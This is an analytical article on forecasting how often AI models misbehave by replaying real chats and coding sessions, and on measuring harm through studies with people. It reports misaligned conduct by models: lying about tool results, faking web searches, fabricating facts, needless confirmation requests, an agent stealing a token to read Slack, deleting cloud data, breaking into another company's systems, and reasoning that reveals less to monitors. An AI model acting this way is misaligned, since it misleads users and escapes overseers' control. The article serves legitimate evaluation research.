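The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions. The researchers left out the same traffic they had excluded when calculating GPT-5.4's harassment rate (business customers, temporary chats and so on), as well as traffic from OpenAI employees and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

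For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the final reply in each conversation.

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on a public website on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. Both sets of forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but a developer deciding in early March whether to release GPT-5.4 wouldn't have had the second set. The revision also wasn't an improvement in every category. For harassment, the revised forecast was 36.5 cases per 100,000 replies, further from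 the observed 63.4 than the 46.6 in OpenAI's system card.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. The researchers replayed old conversations with models whose production data they already had.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Across the three forecast models, the 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5×. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

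These figures are less impressive than they look, because most categories keep roughly the same rate from one model to the next. GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and anyone who knew GPT-5.2's rates could have guessed which categories would be common. The log-scale correlation with GPT-5.4's observed rates, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's observed rates. The median error is about 1.5× in both cases.

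Williams and colleagues had anticipated this rival. Their main registered hypothesis was that the replay would forecast better than simply assuming that nothing would change. To test it, they gave each forecast a loss:

loss = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate. On average, a forecaster gets the smallest loss by giving the true rate. The table shows ten of the 20 categories. Its last column is the replay's loss minus the no-change forecast's loss, in units of 0.00001, so a negative number means the replay had the lower loss.

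| Category | GPT-5.2, observed per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | +3.4 |
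| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |

The replay's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools, in which the model misreports what a tool returned or invents a result. The rate was forecast to triple, and it did. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

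The replay had the smaller loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly larger. To test whether chance could explain the average difference, the researchers reversed the signs of the category differences in every possible combination. In 66% of combinations, the average was at least as favourable to the replay as the observed one (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the hypothesis that the replay is better.

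A few common categories decided this result, because the loss grows with the observed rate. The replay's gains and losses across the 11 categories of disallowed content almost exactly cancel out, and it would have come out ahead if fabricated facts had been left out. Because of a typing error, the researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. The replay was ahead on average with the wrong number (p = 0.20), but correcting it put the replay behind. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and reported the corrected result.

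Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better in categories whose rate changed more. It had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This difference partly follows from how they divided the categories, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5× in the first group and by less than 1.5× in the second. A developer also doesn't know before release which group a category will fall into.

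The developer does know when the replay predicts a large change. Going by the published rates, the replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, calculator hacking and fabricated facts), the replay predicted a large fall, but the rate rose.

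Some of those false signals come from comparing a replay with real traffic. If the replay set-up suppresses a behaviour, every model will look better in a replay than in production. Comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one removes much of this bias, and the researchers used this comparison to predict whether rates would rise or fall. Over the three releases, they got the direction right for 84% of the categories that changed by at least 1.5×, and did better than OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests where both were available.

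The GPT-5.4 forecasts for disallowed content also tended to be too low, which is a worse error for a release decision than being too high. Eight of the 11 were below the observed rate, two were above it and one was exact. They add up to 221.5 flags per 100,000 replies, compared with 311.5 in production.

### Two sources of error

A replay can be wrong because its technical set-up differs from the live service, or because people's conversations have changed since the researchers collected the prefixes. Williams and colleagues separated these with a further replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own production conversations (5.4 → 5.4). They made three comparisons:

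- The environment error is the gap between the 5.4 → 5.4 replay and GPT-5.4's production rate. The model and the conversations are the same, so the gap must come from the set-up (or from chance).
- The prefix error is the gap between the 5.4 → 5.2 replay and the 5.4 → 5.4 replay. The model and the set-up are the same, so the gap comes from the change in conversations.
- The full error is the gap between the 5.4 → 5.2 replay and the production rate.

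Each error is the larger rate divided by the smaller. The two component errors multiply if they are in the same direction and partly cancel if they aren't. Suppose the production rate is 30, the replay on the model's own conversations gives 10, and the replay on older conversations gives 20. The environment error is then 3× (30/10) and the prefix error is 2× (20/10), but the full error is only 1.5× (30/20). A forecast can therefore be close to the production rate even when both component errors are large.

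For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. If the set-up had been perfect, the worst error would have been about 2.5×, so the environment error alone was at least 8× for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they say they have since fixed this.

That's encouraging, because engineers can improve a set-up more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the 2.5× figure comes from one pair of models released about three months apart, in a product that changed only gradually. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

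OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the set-up has improved. When GPT-5.5 answered prefixes from its own conversations, replay and production differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the gaps for disallowed content, but it could not explain several of those for misaligned behaviour.

The GPT-5.6 card also uses the method more cautiously. It compares a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, with a replay of GPT-5.5, and tests whether each difference could be due to chance. Two changes in disallowed content passed the test. Sexual content rose from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies about mental health fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%. But the threshold was lenient (p < 0.1) and OpenAI didn't correct for testing many categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories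 could appear to have changed.

### Grader errors at low rates

Every rate so far measures how often a grader flags replies, and some of those flags are wrong. Suppose that 10 replies in 100,000 are actually bad, and that the grader flags 90% of bad replies (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of acceptable ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Really bad | Really acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
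| Not flagged | 1 | 99,890 | 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 flags, or 8%, are correct, and the flagged rate is about 11 times the true one.

Epidemiologists, who use imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease is, correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With unrounded numbers, the flagged rate in the example is 0.10899%. Subtracting 0.1% leaves 0.00899%, and dividing that by 0.899 gives 0.01%, or 10 per 100,000.

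The correction works only if the false-positive rate is known very precisely. If the developer believes it is 0.09%, the formula gives 21 per 100,000, twice the true rate, and at 0.11% it gives about −1, which is impossible. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 380,000 acceptable replies by hand. Checking the 109 flagged replies takes much less work. If 9 turn out to be actually bad, dividing 9 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the right answer of 10. Sensitivity is then the only unknown, although measuring it requires a set of bad replies that is typical of real use.

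OpenAI's graders must have false-positive rates well below 0.1% in many categories. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, they flagged only 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm, so the false-positive rate was no higher than 0.0037% even if every flag was wrong. But most of the flags could still be false. OpenAI says that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

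The check after release can't reveal this kind of error, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. The error can even make a forecast look more accurate. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 in the replay and 40 per 100,000 in production, so the forecast is off by a factor of 4. If the grader adds 100 false alarms per 100,000 to each, the rates become 110 and 140, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.3. To find out how many bad replies users got, someone has to read a sample of the flagged replies.

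Some categories also depend on the grader reading the model's private reasoning. The "fabricated facts" label, for example, requires signs in the reasoning that the model doesn't believe what it tells the user. If future models write down less of their reasoning, or learn to disguise it, the measured rate could fall while the behaviour stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already reports that Astra's written reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's and gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour.

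### Failures that nobody has listed

Graders look only for listed failures, so the third step of the method, the audit, has to find the rest. Its only success so far is finding calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found it when they later audited a replay of that model, and a replay before release would have warned OpenAI. The old conversations contained no calculator hacking because earlier models didn't do it, but ordinary questions were enough to elicit it from the new model.

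For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of production replies. This threshold follows from assuming that an audit of about 700,000 conversations would catch any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average in such a sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

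The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, which fits the hypothesis. The weak point is the assumption that an audit never misses anything that occurs ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, which was GPT-5.1's most common misaligned behaviour and therefore fairly easy to find.

The 0.003% rate also applies to the audit after release, when there were 700,000 conversations to search. Before release, the researchers had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's period to take prefixes from. A behaviour with the same rate would occur about six times on average in a replay of that size, and fewer than ten times in about 93% of such replays. OpenAI puts the practical limit for measuring a known behaviour at about one in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures need adversarial searches or importance sampling.

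### Replaying the work of agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running programs or sending requests over a network. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because what the agent does next depends on what its tools return, and a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The developer can't easily restore every file and website to its earlier state, and running an untested model on live systems to see whether it does damage would be reckless.

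Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, and replayed the last turn of each with GPT-5.5. To make the imitation convincing, they gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- It had the record of the original session, so that it could return the same result if the new model made the same call.
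- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on that copy.
- It could look up past tool calls and their results from other sessions.
- It had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, this judge would pick the simulated ending half the time. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds.

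That result shows that this judge couldn't tell the endings apart, but a better judge might. The simulator was itself GPT-5.4, and the researchers had improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds. The test also used only sessions for which OpenAI could recover the full state of the code, and these may be easier to imitate than the rest.

More importantly, a simulation can look right and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose that in one session in 1,000, which is about how rare serious misbehaviour is, a real tool would have tempted the agent to do something destructive, and the simulator never reproduces this. Even a judge that spotted every such session, and guessed on the others, would reduce the simulation's win rate only from 50% to 49.95%. The record of the original session is also least useful when the new model acts differently from the old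 one, which is how a new kind of misbehaviour is likely to begin.

A more direct test is to compare failure rates in replays with those in real use. OpenAI says that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real rates. OpenAI also used replays to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. It then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. This is probably the best evidence that the method works for agents, although some of the prefixes came from sessions with a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the prediction easier.

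OpenAI used the same approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%), a difference too large to attribute to chance. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly picked the simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was somewhat easier to detect than in the earlier study. Astra's reasoning in these replays also mentioned being tested more often than the reasoning in the original sessions did, which could make its behaviour look better than it is.

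### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI can't share them. They can use WildChat, a set of conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the failure rates with those in production.

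Predictions based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. These are respectable results for conversations that were two to three years old and came from people who knew strangers might read them.

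*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post covering five models, reports a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat and production failure rates. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. An outside auditor could therefore tell a failure that affects one reply in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000, but often couldn't tell whether a new version of a model had halved its failure rate.

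WildChat did much worse on the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. (They also give an average error of 3.6× for all eight categories of misalignment, including those six, so the factor of 37 must come from a different kind of average, perhaps one dominated by a few very large errors.) WildChat probably did worse on these six because it contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

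Auditors outside OpenAI usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varies a lot by category. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense, because a reader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

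A public dataset also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking was almost the same as the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to probe for serious misalignment (rank correlation 0.97). They suggest that everyday chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as overconfidence and sloppy instruction-following. The data don't show which explanation is right, but the second would make Petri's overall score a less reliable warning of catastrophes.

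None of this shows that WildChat would predict failure rates for another company's chatbot. Its conversations came from people using OpenAI's models, and the production data that confirmed the estimates came from ChatGPT. Other developers could find out by running the same comparison on their own traffic.

### Privacy and independent checks

OpenAI replays conversations only from users who have allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Before the analysis, its software removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and the researchers published only totals. However, people with embarrassing or illegal requests may well use a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, so the replayed conversations could contain too few of the requests that matter most for safety. The published check can't detect such a bias, because the production sample has the same exclusions.

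Privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to verify the forecasts. OpenAI trained the models, chose the categories, built the graders, made the forecasts and measured the outcomes. Registering the forecasts in public makes them harder to adjust quietly afterwards, and it is a good sign that the paper openly reports its failed hypothesis and its typing error. But readers still have to trust OpenAI's account of the data. Press coverage has added little scrutiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the successes and several of the limitations, but leaves out the failed test against the previous model's rates.

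OpenAI could allow an outside check without handing over conversations. An auditor could choose the prefixes at random on OpenAI's own computers, run a grader that OpenAI had not seen, and take away only the counts. Another developer could also test whether the published method works outside ChatGPT by applying it to its own releases.

Even OpenAI has not checked all of its forecasts. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in that model's system card, but later changed its replay software so much that, according to OpenAI, a fair comparison with production data was not feasible. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI promises to prioritize such checks in future. The same problem will recur if the software changes that much with every release. Keeping the old version running until the forecasts have been checked would prevent this, but would use some extra computing power.

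### Changing use and new capabilities

Forecasting from replayed conversations relies on people continuing to ask for similar things. School terms, elections and new features change what people type, and so do new models, as users learn what they are good at. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour in mid-March using conversations from 11 December to 31 January, which included the Christmas holidays. They now think using only the most recent conversations may be better, since failure rates change even while the same model is in use.

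Recent conversations can't show how a model will handle requests that nobody has made yet. Suppose a company releases a model that can book and pay for travel. Last month's conversations will contain questions about flights, but few instructions to buy a ticket, because the old model couldn't buy one. Replaying them with the new model would give a good estimate of how often it gets baggage rules wrong, but almost no information about how often it spends money without permission, a failure that might become common within a week of release.

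The most serious failures may also happen outside the product whose conversations the developer replays. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI cites the incident as a case of severe misalignment in its earlier models, and responded with stricter controls on training and evaluation. ChatGPT conversations and employees' coding sessions are unlikely to contain a situation like that one, so replaying more of them would not have helped much. OpenAI would also have to sample prefixes from its own evaluations and training runs to forecast such behaviour by replay.

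## The view that harm can only be measured with people

A replay of a real conversation ends with the model's new reply, which the person who asked the question never sees. Some researchers think this leaves out the most important part, how the person responds, because an output is not in itself a harm. Someone who gets a wrong drug dose from a chatbot may ignore it, spot the mistake, misread it as the right dose, or take the pills.

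The formula for expected harm includes P(harm | bad, s), the chance that a bad output in situation s leads to harm. Testing a model on its own can't measure this chance, so researchers who think harm can only be measured with people want to observe people using AI systems, in experiments or in ordinary life.

### Why outputs are not enough

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about harms that build up through repeated use. In a hypothetical example, a student talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student gradually comes to depend on the companion, and it starts to shape the student's decisions.

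Ibrahim and colleagues have three complaints about current tests. Most tests consist of one prompt and one reply, but some behaviour, such as a model claiming to have human-like desires, may appear only after several turns. Most tests also treat all users alike. They cite evidence that models are more toxic towards African American English than towards Standard American English, and that models' refusals vary with who the user appears to be. Finally, the tests measure text and not its effect, so finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

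Developers could address the first two complaints by replaying long conversations and sampling more kinds of user. They would need to recruit people only for the third.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues made a similar case in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which divides evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For false news stories, capability tests measure whether the model can write them, human interaction tests measure whether readers believe them, and systemic impact studies measure whether they reduce trust in the news. Most existing evaluations are capability tests.

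Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, call immediate outputs first-order effects and their longer-term consequences second-order effects. They think benchmarks' biggest weakness is arguably that they can't account for how people interpret AI outputs and act on them.

All three papers make a good case, by argument alone, that there is a gap between outputs and harm. Experiments are needed to determine how wide the gap is and whether a benchmark will overstate or understate harm.

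### The tests they propose

Ibrahim and colleagues would begin with what the user is trying to do and who might get hurt. A user may set out to harm others, may be harmed while using the model, or may harm someone else by accident. Their example of accidental harm is an employer who trusts a model's biased judgement and turns down a job applicant. The applicant may never have used the model, so a study that measured only users' well-being would miss the harm.

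The evaluator then writes down a causal path from a property of the model to an effect on people. For instance, an unusually empathetic model might lead a user with a mental-health problem to rely on it and put off seeing a professional. An experimenter could vary how empathetic the model is and record both what participants report about themselves and what they do. If the experiment supports the link, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, evaluators can go back to a cheap test of outputs, because they know that the pattern it detects affects people.

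Schwartz and colleagues propose combining red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, with field testing, in which people use it normally. Red teaming would find the failures, and field testing would show how often they occur in regular use.

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which Reva Schwartz led before she left the institute, uses this combination. It has three levels: model testing, red teaming and field testing. The pilot used safe substitutes for dangerous situations. In one task, an application had to discuss television programmes without revealing the plot, as a substitute for protecting sensitive information. The pilot was mostly a trial of the method. Spoilers do little harm, and the task's ecological validity depends on whether an application that protects plot twists would also protect dangerous secrets.

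In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose something similar on a larger scale. Their project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University, centres on a "testing sandbox", a controlled setting in which thousands of people would use commercial AI systems remotely to complete realistic tasks. Participants would describe what happened, including any confusion, workarounds or decisions to give up. Software would log how many steps they took, whether they overrode the system's advice and whether they went back to their old way of working.

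Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same scenarios in parallel. Human scorers and a language model would then label both sets of records by the same criteria. This allows two useful comparisons:

- The difference between the scripted sessions and the participants' sessions shows what changes when real people are involved.
- The difference between the human labels and the model's labels for the same session shows what an automatic grader misses.

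Suppose a system invents a fact in 11% of scripted sessions and in 11% of sessions with people. A benchmark would treat the two results as equal. However, records of the sessions with people could show that most participants caught the invented fact in a cooking task but copied it into their work in a tax task.

Schwartz and Waters use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, adapt tools and interpret answers. They want to measure this variety, which other evaluators average away. A "metrics hub" would turn the records into indicators of use, extra work, access, risk, value to organizations and wider social effects.

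The plan has two limits as a way of measuring harm. First, FRAME evaluates the AI system and does not directly measure individual participants, which protects them but makes it harder to detect that someone has become lonelier or less skilled. Second, comparing people with scripts shows what the people contribute, but measuring what the AI contributes would require a group of people who did the same tasks without it. Schwartz and colleagues mention counterfactuals in *Reality Check*, but they describe what would happen without the evaluation rather than without the AI.

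Some advocates of these methods also sell them. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue for tests that use data from real users, and Chowdhury has founded a company that builds the infrastructure for such tests. Their argument may still be right, but independent trials are better evidence for it than complaints about benchmarks.

### Medical advice in the hands of the public

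The clearest of those trials is *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

Participants read medical scenarios drawn from ten that doctors had written. They had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and used language models to simulate the participants.

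| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | about 47% | no significant difference from people using a model |
| Simulated people using a model | about 61% | about 57% |

People who used the chatbots were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who didn't, and no better at deciding what to do. Someone who had seen only the first row would have expected the chatbots to help a great deal with diagnosis.

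Some of the loss occurred because participants often left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about. The models then mentioned a relevant condition in only about 65% to 73% of conversations. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. If a model named a relevant condition in at least 65% of conversations, and participants gave one in at most 34.5% of their answers, then in roughly 30% of cases or more the model had named one and the participant left it out. The models usually offered several possibilities, and people without medical training had to guess which mattered.

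This exposes a gap in the formula for expected harm, which counts only harm that follows a bad output. A reply that lists three conditions, one of them correct, would pass many graders, and the reader may still pick the wrong one. For a given situation s, the full chance of harm is:

P(harm | s) = P(bad | s) × P(harm | bad, s) + P(acceptable | s) × P(harm | acceptable, s)

Suppose that 5% of replies are bad, and that harm follows 10% of the bad replies and 2% of the acceptable ones. Harm then follows a bad reply in 0.5% of all cases and an acceptable reply in 1.9%. Some of these people would have come to harm without a chatbot, so these figures do not measure the harm the chatbot causes. Still, a developer that halved its failure rate would be addressing the smaller group of cases.

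The trial does not give a value for P(harm | bad, s), because nobody in it was ill and choosing the wrong answer to a written scenario harms no one. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario can convey and has a stronger reason to ask follow-up questions, but may also be frightened or confused. The results could therefore understate or overstate how well real patients would do. They do show that the models' ability to diagnose these cases was a poor guide to how well people would do using the models.

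### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models score well on biology tests. The worry about dangerous knowledge is that an untrained person with a model's help might therefore manage laboratory work that used to require an expert. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing viruses. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either language models or the internet only. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

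The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal.

Because the counts are so small, a standard calculation puts the true difference anywhere from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the group with models. A 7-point advantage would mean that models double a novice's chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the study would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had.

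The individual tasks carry more information because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells with models and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with language models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. They also chose this analysis after the trial, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial to test.

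For this kind of misuse, a "bad output" is a correct and useful answer given to someone who should not have it. The trial suggests that such answers from mid-2025 models seldom enabled novices to complete the whole sequence when they would otherwise have failed. Anyone who judged the danger from these novices by a model's high score on a biology test would probably have overestimated it. The result is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack and may need only the missing knowledge.

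Both trials measured the effect of access to a model, averaged over everything the participants chose to ask and everything they ignored. That is close to what a regulator wants to know about a product as a whole. To measure the effect of one bad reply, researchers would need to do something more, such as insert known errors into some participants' conversations at random and see who acts on them.

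In each trial, the model could do more on its own than people could do with it. The benchmark therefore understated the risk in the Oxford study, where the ability protects people, and overstated it in the laboratory trial, where the ability is dangerous. This means an evaluator can't account for human use by adjusting all scores in the same direction.

### Counting people in real use

Trials are small, but chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and developers can look for signs of trouble in those users' conversations. When OpenAI published its estimates for psychosis and mania in October 2025, it also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people a week.

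Like the estimates for psychosis and mania, this one measures exposure. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and the count is the same whether the model's advice led them to call a helpline or made them worse.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to study how conversations with Claude affect people. They used an automated classifier on about 1.5 million conversations to look for "disempowerment", in which a user's beliefs, values or actions stop being their own. For example, a user might come to believe a conspiracy theory that the model keeps confirming, or send a partner a model-written message word for word and regret it.

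Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential more favourably than others, so a developer that uses ratings to judge whether its product is good for people could draw the wrong conclusion.

The study measures only potential harm. A transcript can show that a model endorsed a delusion, and sometimes that the user said they acted on it, but it seldom shows what happened afterward. It also doesn't show whether the user would have found the same encouragement in an online forum. The study comes closer to measuring harm than a count of policy violations does, but it still has to infer whether the model's output led to harm.

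Incident databases collect reports of real cases in which an AI system seems to have caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, draws its reports mostly from the press. A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible. But a hundred reports could come from a thousand conversations or from a billion, and because the databases don't record the total, they can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs.

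Reporting also depends on who notices the harm. Newspapers will cover a lawsuit over a death, but no one will report that a thousand people each made a slightly worse decision about a pension. If the number of reports doubles in a year, the cause could be more harm, more users or more journalists covering the subject. Schwartz and Waters add that incident logs lag behind events and can suffer from survivorship bias.

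### The missing comparison

None of these sources gives a causal rate of harm, because none shows what would have happened otherwise. In an invented example, 5,000 of 100,000 people in crisis who write to a chatbot get a bad reply, and 150 of those 5,000 come to harm within a month, but these counts don't show how many of the 150 would have come to harm anyway.

| | People | Came to harm | Rate |
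|---|---|---|---|
| Got a bad reply | 5,000 | 150 | 3.0% |
| Got an acceptable reply | 95,000 | 950 | 1.0% |
| Similar to those who got a bad reply, but got an acceptable one | 5,000 | 110 | 2.2% |

Comparing the people who got bad replies with similar people who got an acceptable reply, in the third row, gives a fair estimate that the bad replies harmed 40 people. The first row alone would put the number at 150, and subtracting the 1.0% in the second row would lower it to 100. But people in deeper trouble may write longer and stranger messages, which are more likely to draw a bad reply, so the groups in the first two rows may have differed from the start.

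Researchers can't fill in the third row from a chat log, because it describes people who are alike in ways the log may not record. Random assignment creates such a group. Researchers can also look for cases where something close to chance decided which reply people got, such as a software update that reached some users a week before others. Either way, they have to use a survey or health records to find out how people are doing afterwards.

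The right comparison also depends on the question. A developer choosing between two versions of a model would compare the new version with the old one. For a parent or a health service, the alternative may be no chatbot, a search engine, or a wait of several weeks for an appointment. A chatbot that gives worse advice than a doctor could still prevent harm among people who would otherwise have asked nobody, while causing harm among people who would have gone to the doctor.

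Combining chat logs with surveys helps only partly. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, but because participants chose how much to use it, the trial can't show whether heavy use made them lonely or loneliness led them to use it more.

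### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have another language model play the human. Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation partly by whether a model's response "makes harm more or less likely". This is a demanding definition because it is causal, and in practice a grader has to judge the response's effect on harm from the text.

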